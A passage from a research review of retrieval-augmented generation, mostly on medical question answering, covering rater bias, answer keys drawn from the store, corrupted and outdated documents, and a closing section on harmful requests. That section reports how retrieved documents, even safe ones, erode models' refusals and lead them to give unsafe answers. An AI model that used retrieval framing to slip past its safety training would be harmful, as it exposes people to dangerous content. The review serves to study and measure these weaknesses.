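| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | 0.36 (not significant) | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 4% | 0.30 (not significant) | 0.64 |

On the first 50 questions, accuracy rose mostly in the weaker models. DeepSeek and GPT-5 already averaged more than 4 out of 5 without the guideline, so they had little room to improve. On the added questions, DeepSeek averaged only 3.68 without the guideline and gained as much as any model. The gain therefore seems to depend on how much a model's own answers lack on the particular questions, as the break-even condition predicts, rather than on a fixed ranking of strong and weak models.

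Some of the remaining errors came from retrieval. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the right section of the guideline directly, it averaged 4.96 and produced no hallucinations. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) found a larger retrieval problem with 85 questions on two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 20% to 58% correct and cut its wrong answers from 33% to 15%. Four models still gave some wrong answers with retrieval, and the researchers traced 80% of these to the retriever. For instance, it confused surgery on an artery with stenting, or returned tables that the software had made unreadable by splitting up the document.

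### When raters can tell which answers used documents

People who mark answers may favour the system they expect to do better, so researchers hide which system wrote each answer. Vollmer and colleagues found that this had not worked in their study. Their main retrieval system, a custom version of ChatGPT with the guideline uploaded, cited the guideline in 89% of its answers, which made them recognisable. They therefore deleted the citations, shuffled the answers and had three surgeons mark them again. The surgeons were also asked to guess whether each answer had used the guideline, and they were right 98.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

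The custom ChatGPT's average accuracy score rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with raters favouring answers they recognized. The neurologists in the whitelisting experiment were also blinded, but answers that draw on only two neurology sites may be just as easy to recognize.

Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't told which answers had used the guideline, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because it was given the same text as the surgeons and could have responded to the same cues. The researchers validated it by showing that its scores agreed closely with those of the surgeons, whose blinding had failed, and they acknowledge that this is circular.

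In the first round of human marking, the surgeons found hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from the custom ChatGPT and in only 1.3% of answers from Mistral Small without the guideline, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 later flagged 36% of Mistral's answers without the guideline. In the second round, the surgeons and Claude Sonnet 5 reported similar overall rates, 16.5% and 18.2%. The size of the fall from 42% to 4% therefore depends heavily on who marks the answers, although its direction was the same for all five models.

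Answer length is another possible explanation, because shorter answers have less room for errors. With the guideline, the average answer shrank from 484 words to 264. Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length statistically and still found a very large reduction in hallucinations.

Automated judges may also be better at checking groundedness than truth. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) compared a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with two human experts on 100 answers about public health. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the two experts was 0.64 and 0.71 on whether an answer stuck to the official guidance, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other. It was 0.06 and 0.17, close to chance, on whether the answer was factually consistent with that guidance. The experts'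 agreement with each other on this second question was only 0.46.

### Answer keys taken from the store

A more basic difficulty is that, in each of these experiments, many of the questions, the correct answers and the documents in the store come from the same source. Vollmer and colleagues took their reference answers from the guideline they then gave to the models. Masanneck and colleagues based their questions on one academy's guidelines and whitelisted that academy's sites. Nishisako and colleagues wrote half of their questions from the cancer centre's own pages.

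In the clearest case, Feldman and colleagues tested language models on 7,929 multiple-choice questions about British public health guidance. A language model wrote each question from a single passage of the guidance, and the tested models could retrieve from a store of all 5,358 passages. Without retrieval, the best score was 92.5%, by GPT-4.5. With retrieval, most of the models scored about 98% or 99%, including some small enough to run on a single computer.

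This kind of score measures agreement with the source. A test written from the old fasting leaflet would therefore reward the chatbot for repeating the leaflet and penalize a model that had no documents but gave the current rule. The German mouth cancer guideline dates from March 2021, and the researchers questioned the models in late 2025 and in 2026, so a model that had learned a newer recommendation could have lost marks for giving it.

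The questions can also bias the comparison. Seventeen of the 50 mouth cancer questions were about the strength of a recommendation or the grade of evidence behind it. These are facts about the guideline more than about cancer, and a model without the document is unlikely to know them all. The standard instructions called for current medical guidelines but didn't name the German one, so a model might reasonably have followed another country's.

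For some purposes, operators want a chatbot to agree with its source. A hospital that has adopted a national guideline needs a chatbot that follows it. Agreement with the mouth cancer guideline is also usually a good sign that an answer is right, because 24 medical societies and organizations developed it. But these tests provide much less evidence of how a vetted store performs on questions that users think up themselves. When Nishisako and colleagues asked questions from outside the centre's website, the chatbots that relied on it answered none of them. Feldman and colleagues note that their benchmark contains no such questions.

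An answer key drawn from one passage can also be too strict. In a version of their test without answer options, Feldman and colleagues had a judge check whether each answer stayed within the passage its question came from. The best model passed only 64% of the time. Some of the failed answers may have been correct statements from other parts of the guidance, which the judge couldn't see.

Masanneck and colleagues concede that the match between their questions and their whitelist may have contributed to the gains. But they conclude that authoritative sources matter more than the particular website, because OpenEvidence, a commercial medical service that searches a much wider body of literature, answered 82% of the same questions correctly. That score is closer to what the two stronger Sonar versions achieved on the open web (80% and 81%) than with the whitelist (88% and 89%), so it is at least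 as consistent with the match explaining the gains. OpenEvidence doesn't disclose which model it uses, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A better test, which Masanneck and colleagues suggest, would keep the American questions and whitelist European guidelines.

### Results with separate answer keys

When the answer key comes from somewhere other than the store, the gains are usually smaller and sometimes disappear. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on ten sets of medical questions, using four stores: research abstracts from PubMed, medical textbooks, doctors' replies on an online health service, and Yahoo Answers. On three sets of multiple-choice exam questions, four of the five models averaged lower scores with every store than with no documents. Mistral 7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending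 on the store. Only Llama 3.1 70B improved with any store, by at most half a percentage point.

On seven sets of open questions, the average change was also small, except on BioASQ, where retrieval from PubMed clearly helped. Experts had written the BioASQ questions from PubMed articles, so the biggest gain came where the questions and the stored documents came from the same source. This fits the idea that results are inflated when the answer key and the documents share a source, but it also fits the simpler explanation that retrieval helps when the store contains the answer.

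Vetted sources did not do consistently better than Yahoo Answers in these tests. But this is weak evidence against vetting, because the test questions may have had few direct answers in any of the four stores. Also, the scores for open questions measured overlap in wording with a reference answer, so they could miss a dangerous error.

Even relevant passages didn't always improve answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions for which every retriever had found passages with enough information to answer. With keyword retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 41% to 66% correct, but Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, fell from 38% to 35%. Some models, then, used the evidence poorly, whereas Vach and colleagues had found mostly retrieval errors.

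Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, obtained better results with a document store that suited the exam. They gave 14 models 449 questions that cardiologists use to prepare for certification, and a store of 123 guidelines and textbook documents. All 14 improved, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. The strongest, DeepSeek R1, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 33 percentage points and reached 57.5%. Part of that gain came from retrieval correcting the model's tendency to choose answer A, rather than from cardiology knowledge.

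Smaller tests gave similar results. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a Swedish exam for doctors from 52% to 66%. Better answer formatting may also have contributed to the gain, since the benchmark marks an answer wrong if it omits the letter of the chosen option. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* found that, on rheumatology cases, retrieval helped small models most consistently and large ones less.

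### Pooled results and newer models

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, shows that hardly anyone has measured whether retrieval improves accuracy in dementia care. Its abstract states that retrieval "improved usability without improving accuracy", which appears to contradict the more favourable experiments. However, only one of the 11 studies used retrieval, and the result reported from it is about usability. Twenty caregivers gave ADQueryAid, a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with retrieval, 83.8 points for usability, compared with 72.5 for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Since the two chatbots used different models, even that difference may not be due to retrieval. The finding of no improvement in accuracy came from another study, which changed the instructions given to the model and used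 no retrieval, so it is not evidence that retrieval fails to improve accuracy.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that retrieval has a moderate benefit. Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of biomedical uses by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If that ratio applied to accuracy, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly would rise to about 67%, and one at 85% would rise to about 88%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* reports a larger difference. Systems with some form of added support ranked the correct disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. But that support included extra training and multi-step reasoning as well as retrieval, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of documents.

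None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much a vetted store helps those models. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the results are mixed but mostly favourable. In the mouth cancer test, its hallucination rate fell from 28% to 4%, but its gain in accuracy was significant only on the added questions. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* drew its questions from systematic reviews of medical research. Supplying three abstracts from an ordinary PubMed search raised GPT-5's score from 67.8% to 75.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 60.3% to 79.9% and overtook it. When the researchers supplied the abstract of the review behind each question, both models exceeded 90%.

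Vollmer and colleagues expect retrieval to remain useful even if future models learn the content of guidelines in training, because it lets a doctor trace each recommendation to a particular version of a guideline and check it there.

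## Experiments that alter the quality, relevance, novelty and age of the store

To find out which property of the documents makes a difference, researchers change one at a time, for instance by putting false answers into correct documents or adding old versions of a page next to the current one. Comparing a vetted store with no store can't separate the effects of these properties.

### Deliberate damage to a clean store

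In *RAGStress*, three Amazon researchers, Yang, Ma and Du, started from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference document that names the correct answer. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve damaged versions of every document, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
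- Contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that a different answer is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure in the correct answer, for example from 100 to 10.
- "Relevance poisoning" adds irrelevant text.

Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, which makes 52,500 answers in all. The conditions were no documents, clean documents, each of the twelve kinds of damaged document, and a store with all the versions mixed together. The retriever returned five passages each time, and the prompt didn't warn the models that a passage might be wrong. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the levels of severity:

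| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
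| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean documents, every model scored at least 98.6%, including Llama, which scored only 42.3% without retrieval. A test using only clean documents would have shown almost no difference between the five models. With factually corrupted documents, scores ranged from 27% to 75%. Every model fell below its no-retrieval baseline, although the drop for Opus is small enough that it could be chance. Obviously wrong answers lowered scores about as much as subtly wrong ones.

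A model's accuracy without documents did not predict how well it resisted false ones. Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus without documents but scored 45 points lower when the documents were false. The false documents must have caused Qwen to lose at least 64% of the correct answers it would have given without them, compared with at least 5% for Opus.

### How much wrong evidence retrieval can bear

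These figures can go straight into the break-even condition, in which p is accuracy without documents, g is accuracy with right evidence and b is accuracy with wrong evidence. Suppose that every question gets either wholly right or wholly wrong evidence, and that a share w gets wrong evidence. Accuracy with retrieval is then

(1 − w)g + wb

Setting this equal to p and solving for w gives the share of wrong evidence at which retrieval stops paying:

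w = (g − p) ÷ (g − b)

For Qwen, that is (100.0 − 83.1) ÷ (100.0 − 29.9) = 16.9 ÷ 70.1, or about 24%. For Opus, it is (99.7 − 78.6) ÷ (99.7 − 74.7) = 21.1 ÷ 25.0, or about 84%. The same calculation gives 27% for Sonnet, 46% for DeepSeek and 79% for Llama.

Opus and Llama both tolerate a lot of wrong evidence, but for different reasons. Opus often rejects a false document. Llama almost always follows it, but its accuracy without documents was only 27.2%, barely better than guessing among four options, so wrong evidence could do little harm.

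None of these percentages would carry over to a real store. Every clean document contains a sentence that gives the letter of the correct answer, so a model only has to copy it, and few patient leaflets state an answer so directly. If correct evidence brought accuracy to 90% instead of nearly 100%, Qwen's break-even point would fall to about 11% and Opus's to about 75%.

The baseline for Opus also looks too low. Opus scored eight points below Sonnet 4, a model nine months older. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each response as the answer, so it may have read a response that began with "Based on" as a B. If Opus's true baseline were 90% and its other scores were right, its break-even point would be about 39%. Yang and colleagues offer the benchmark for comparing systems and kinds of damage, not for forecasting failure rates.

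### Contradictions and mixed stores

In the contradiction condition, every document still contained the correct answer, yet four of the five models did worse than with no documents. Sonnet was right about half the time, as a model would be if it ignored its own knowledge and picked at random between the two answers. Qwen and Llama did worse than that, which suggests that they leaned toward the added statement, perhaps because it came last. Opus scored 89%, ten points above its baseline, so it benefited even from documents that contradicted themselves.

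The three levels of severity ran from hedged contradictions to bold, unqualified ones. Four of the models scored lowest at the middle level, where Sonnet scored 41%, compared with 56% at each of the other two. But no human checked the severity labels, and the pattern may come from how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the statements.

In a real store, contradictions more often arise between documents. The mixed condition is closer to this, because the retriever searched the clean documents and all twelve damaged versions together. About 79% of the passages it returned were damaged, but Opus, DeepSeek and Llama still did much better than with no documents. Qwen did about the same as with no documents, and Sonnet scored four points lower.

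The 79% figure sounds worse than it is, because half of the damaged versions have only a typo or some irrelevant text and still name the correct answer. If the retriever returned every kind of damage equally often, about 60% of the passages supported only the correct answer, 20% supported only a wrong one, and 20% supported both. *RAGStress* doesn't test the harder case of a store in which several old editions of a leaflet outnumber the current one.

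### Irrelevant text that left the answer in place

Yang and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant text is nearly harmless, since it lowered no model's score by more than five points on average. The main part of their paper says that they created the irrelevant text by replacing a document's content with uninformative filler. If the content had been replaced, the models would have had to fall back on their own knowledge, and Llama would have scored about 42%, but it scored between 89% and 97%.

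The paper's appendix explains why. The documents were damaged only by adding two or three off-topic sentences to the end, which left the correct answer in place. The experiment shows that models can find an answer in a slightly cluttered passage, but not how they handle a passage that doesn't contain the answer, which is what "irrelevant" usually means.

The result for numeric typos has a similar weakness. The damaged documents still gave the letter of the correct option, so a model could choose it and ignore the wrong figure. If someone types 100 units instead of 10 in a leaflet on insulin, the answer itself is wrong, and there is no option letter to point to the right one. The factual corruption results are probably a better guide to the effect of that kind of typo.

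### Passages that distract

Other experiments do test passages without the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage tempts a model to answer anyway. They told the model to answer from the passage and to abstain if the answer wasn't there. The distracting effect of a passage is then

1 − (probability that the model abstains)

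A passage that the model always recognizes as useless scores 0, and one that always draws an answer scores 1.

The researchers then paired a distracting passage with one that contained the answer. With the answer passage alone, seven models of up to 70 billion parameters correctly answered between 79% and 84% of a set of search-engine questions. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by up to about five percentage points. Adding one with an effect above 0.8 reduced it by 6 to 12 points, with the largest model losing 6.

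Some of the strongest distractors mentioned a wrong answer without endorsing it. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). A distracting passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage and the relevant one, a small model, Falcon-3-3B, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the extra passage only discussed other songs by the same singer. This fits the results in *RAGStress*, where models coped with irrelevant material but not with a wrong answer.

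Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that passage for the experiment, but ordinary searches also return strongly distracting passages. Among passages without the answer, those that the retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and re-ranking made the top few even more so. A good retriever favors passages that resemble a good answer, and this resemblance also makes the wrong ones more likely to mislead the model. Better search therefore finds the right passage more often, but the wrong passages it still returns do more harm.

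Training can reduce the problem. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with strongly distracting passages. On new questions for which no passage had the answer, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. On questions for which a passage did have the answer, training with distracting passages improved accuracy slightly less than training on ordinary search results did.

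The rest of the system affects whether distraction outweighs the benefit of retrieval in practice. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a conventional retrieval system lowered GPT-4o's share of factual medical answers from 68% to 62%. That comparison covers the whole system, so it can't show how much of the drop came from distracting passages.

### Passages that don't settle the question

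It also makes sense to judge everything the retriever returns as a whole, because one passage may be useless while the five that come with it are enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if a reader could give a plausible, definite answer from it. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Text is insufficient if it contradicts itself and gives no way to decide between the versions.

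Sufficient text doesn't have to be true, so an operator who checks only for sufficiency will catch gaps in the store but not errors.

Joren and colleagues collected 115 difficult questions with retrieved text, and people judged whether each text was sufficient to answer its question. The models' answers show that they handle gaps in the text badly. A hallucination here is any answer that is neither correct nor an abstention.

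| Model | Sufficient text: correct / abstained / hallucinated | Insufficient text: correct / abstained / hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| Gemma 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

Claude hallucinated on 3% of questions when the text was sufficient and on 37% when it wasn't. The models tested were from 2024, and only 52 of the questions had insufficient text, so the exact figures mean little for current systems. But insufficient text is common, making up 55% of the texts on Musique, a test whose questions require combining several facts.

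Merely having documents also made models more likely to answer. In one test, documents reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate from 100% to 18.6% and Claude's from 84.1% to 52%. Many of the new answers were correct, but others were guesses.

A system that abstains whenever the text is insufficient would lose good answers. On the larger test sets, the leading models in most cases still answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step or guessed well. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Training a small model to say "I don't know" worked much less well, and the model abstained less often after the training than before.

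### Outdated passages

An outdated passage is an especially effective distractor because it answers the question, was once correct, and often differs from the current version by a single name or number. To measure its effect, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and turned the facts that had changed into 96,124 questions. For one question, about who is Master of the Horse in the British royal household, the answer changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde.

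The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of these questions with different sets of passages. For each set, the table gives the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order. The paper calls all wrong answers "harmful", even minor ones such as a wrong date for a football match.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% / 62% / 29% | 4% / 81% / 15% | 1% / 97% / 2% |
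| Outdated, plus one distracting | 12% / 5% / 83% | 11% / 9% / 80% | 8% / 21% / 71% |
| Current, plus two distracting | 93% / 3% / 4% | 89% / 6% / 5% | 77% / 19% / 4% |
| Current and outdated, plus one distracting | 81% / 5% / 14% | 67% / 14% / 19% | 54% / 26% / 20% |

With no passages, the models mostly answered that they didn't know. With only an outdated passage, they answered confidently and were nearly always wrong. With a real search over the collection, they also gave fewer wrong answers when the search found neither version of a fact than when it found only the old one.

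The outdated passage turned most of Llama 70B's abstentions into errors. By the break-even condition, the passage was harmless, because the condition doesn't distinguish abstentions from errors and the share of correct answers rose from 9% without passages to 12% with the outdated one. Ouyang and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, and on that scale Llama 70B fell from −19% to −71%.

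Retrieving the current passage alongside an outdated one only partly solves the problem. Replacing one of two distracting passages with an outdated one more than tripled the rate of wrong answers for all three models. GPT-4o, which answered a smaller set of 1,000 questions, went from 93% correct to 78%. Ordinary distracting passages had far less effect, and increasing their number from one to six made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Llama 70B. That seems to conflict with the results of Amiraz and colleagues, but they chose passages known to distract, whereas these came straight from the search results. The tests without an outdated passage also always included at least one distracting passage, so they don't measure the effect of adding the first one.

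The models made these mistakes even though the prompt gave them today's date and the date of each passage, and told them to rely on the most recent information. Changing the order of the passages helped some models and hurt others. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time if the newer one came first and 75% if it came last. Qwen was right 42% of the time with the newer passage first and 70% with it last.

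Retrievers also failed to separate current documents from outdated ones. A keyword search put an outdated document in its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Making the search favour newer documents cut the figure for outdated documents to 50%, but it also cut the figure for current ones to 70%. The embedding model that was better at finding current passages was also better at finding outdated ones. An operator can avoid this trade-off by removing superseded documents from the store.

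All the outdated documents in the experiment were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they were nearly identical to the current ones. Old information on the open web varies more and may be easier for a search engine to separate from current information. But successive editions of a hospital leaflet, like versions of a Wikipedia article, tend to differ only slightly.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

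Both *RAGStress* and *HoH* include documents that conflict with models' parametric knowledge. In *RAGStress*, the model is often right and the document is wrong. In *HoH*, the facts changed after the models' training data ended, so the current document is right and their parametric knowledge is likely to match the outdated one.

The earliest research on such conflicts found that models relied too much on what they had learned. According to the literature review in *RAGStress*, Longpre and colleagues showed in 2021 that models often gave the answer they had learned even when someone had replaced a name in the document. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that the same model could follow the document or not, depending on how the conflict was presented. Also in 2024, Goyal and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on documents.

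The gap between Opus and Qwen in the factual corruption test suggests that models still vary greatly in how readily they trust retrieved documents. Neither trusting nor resisting them is always better, because a model that resists false documents may also resist correct ones. Opus scored 99.7% with clean documents and 74.7% with false ones in the *RAGStress* test, so a model can to some extent use correct documents and still reject false ones. But the test facts are standard exam knowledge that Opus had probably seen in training. It could recognize a false document because it already knew the answer, which it would not if asked about a clinic's new opening hours.

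A high score doesn't show whether a model used the retrieved documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that a model may be able to answer without retrieval and then cite a document that happens to agree. To credit retrieval with a correct answer, an evaluator has to show that the model couldn't produce it without the evidence and that the evidence changed the answer. One way is to run the same system with its documents, without them, and with documents that contradict them. If the answer is the same in all three runs, the documents didn't affect it.

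### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

In theory, retrieval helps most with facts that a model is unlikely to know. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested this in 2022 with 14,000 questions about people, places and works, sorted by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Without retrieval, GPT-3, then one of the largest models, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with six billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, answered about 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so making models larger had mostly improved their knowledge of famous subjects.

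With one retrieved paragraph, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular subjects. On popular subjects, retrieval could lower the accuracy of the large models, because they could already answer correctly without the paragraph, which was sometimes misleading. The researchers therefore had the system search only when the subject was obscure enough. This gave better results than searching every time and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

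Newer models recall far more facts than older ones, but they still recall fewer about obscure subjects. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about little-documented subjects and 39% of those about well-documented ones. About three-quarters of its claims were correct in both cases, so the gap came mostly from omissions rather than more fabrication. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar gap, with 26% and 36%. The experiment didn't use retrieval, so it shows only how much a good document could add.

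The evidence is thinner for recent facts. *HiFi-RAG* (Nuengsigkapian, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without a web search on 100 ordinary questions and 100 about events after its training data ended. The abstract reports a 57.4% improvement on the recent questions, measured by overlap with the wording of a reference answer, but nearly two-thirds of that came from a better prompt. With the same prompt, adding the search raised the score by 3% on the ordinary questions and 5% on the recent ones. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and overlap in wording is a poor measure of correctness.

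Her examples are more informative than the averages. Without a search, the model answered that NASA still planned to launch the Artemis II mission in September 2025, whereas with a search it found the delay to 2026. But it correctly named Osaka as the site of the 2025 World Expo without searching, because the organizers had announced it years before. A document about a recent event therefore gives the model new information only if the event didn't go as planned or nobody had written about it in advance.

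The benefit of retrieval also varies between questions, which an average doesn't show. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) calculated the gain for each question in three test sets. The average gain was positive in all three, but most gains were close to zero, and a minority of questions improved a lot. In HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, more than 30% of the answers got worse.

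The kind of knowledge matters too. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that retrieval helped little on school mathematics problems, where the retrieved passages mostly repeated the question or were irrelevant to it. Occasionally a passage supplied a useful fact, such as the number of pints in a gallon.

Splitting questions by whether the model can answer them alone biases the comparison, because accuracy on the questions it got wrong starts at zero and can't fall, while accuracy on the rest can't rise. *URAG* (2026) split a set of health claims this way and found that retrieval raised accuracy on those the model had got wrong, but even random changes to the model's answers would produce the same pattern. Sorting questions by popularity or date avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's answers.

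*With Argus Eyes* reports that retrievers, like language models, have trouble with obscure subjects because both learn mainly from common examples. The documents that would help a language model most are therefore among the hardest to find. On simple questions about particular people and places, embedding retrievers do far worse than the keyword method BM25, so a store full of rare names probably needs a keyword index as well.

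## Experiments on whether safe documents prevent harmful answers

Several research groups have tested whether answers stay safe when the store contains nothing dangerous, like the health service's store, where no leaflet would help anyone hurt another person. It seems that they should, because false and outdated documents make answers wrong. The groups sent harmful requests to models with and without documents.

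### Harmful questions and a Wikipedia store

An and colleagues collected 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing test sets and gave them to eleven models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered every question twice, once from its own knowledge and once with the five best-matching passages that a keyword search found in English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text, checked each answer against 16 forbidden categories, such as malware, fraud and physical harm.

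With retrieval, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and seven other models also became markedly less safe. The obvious suspect was Wikipedia itself, which does contain some dangerous information. The researchers therefore checked the passages too, and labelled a set of five unsafe if any of them contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer:

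| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
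| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Llama-3-8B was about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer with unsafe documents as with safe ones. But unsafe documents were so rare that 81.8% of its unsafe answers followed document sets judged safe. If a perfect filter had replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, the model's rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, removing roughly a seventh of the increase.

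Some documents labelled safe may be unsafe, because the researchers called a document unsafe only if two models agreed, and then removed false alarms by hand. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole result. If truly safe documents left Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers at 0.3% and unsafe ones raised it to 31.5%, nearly 29% of the document sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe to produce the overall rate of 9.2%.

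Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, so the effect is not inevitable. Zephyr also changed little, but only because it had hardly any safety training to begin with.

Some of the 16 categories, including political campaigning, tailored financial advice and the unauthorized practice of law, are forbidden by policy more than they are dangerous. An and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a store of legal statutes might be right to answer a legal question. However, Llama-3-8B became less safe in all 16 categories, so these few can't account for the whole effect.

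### How a harmless passage can lead to a harmful answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and saw two patterns. In the first, the model used the safe text for a harmful purpose. For example, one retrieved document explained why some people deny climate change and how to counter their arguments, and the model turned it into a misleading speech promoting denial. In the second, the model added harmful details from its training that it would not have given without the documents. The paper doesn't report how common each pattern was.

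They suspect a common cause. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests in plain conversation, and this training may not cover RAG prompts, which are requests to summarize sources. Once the model has started on the summary, it draws on anything it learned in training to give a helpful answer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It reports that models with access to tools still recognize harmful requests but refuse them less reliably.

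Recalled knowledge does not seem to be the only problem, because keeping closely to the documents did not reliably make models safer. An and colleagues measured how closely models did this by pairing harmless questions with random passages, so that any correct answer had to come from the model's own knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, which means it kept to its documents better than any other model in the study, yet it was among those that became much less safe. Letting a model use its own knowledge as well as the documents also made almost no difference to the unsafe rates.

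### Documents with the answer, on the topic, or on something else

When a search engine picks the documents, their content varies from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled it by handing documents directly to the model. They found Wikipedia articles with hazardous details, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that those articles help to answer, and used 346 questions covering 20 kinds of harm. Five open models answered each question under four conditions:

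- no documents
- the article that contains the answer
- articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as gardening.

An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it. Every model gave harmful answers most often when it had the article containing the answer, and least often when it had random articles. A long prompt alone is therefore not enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

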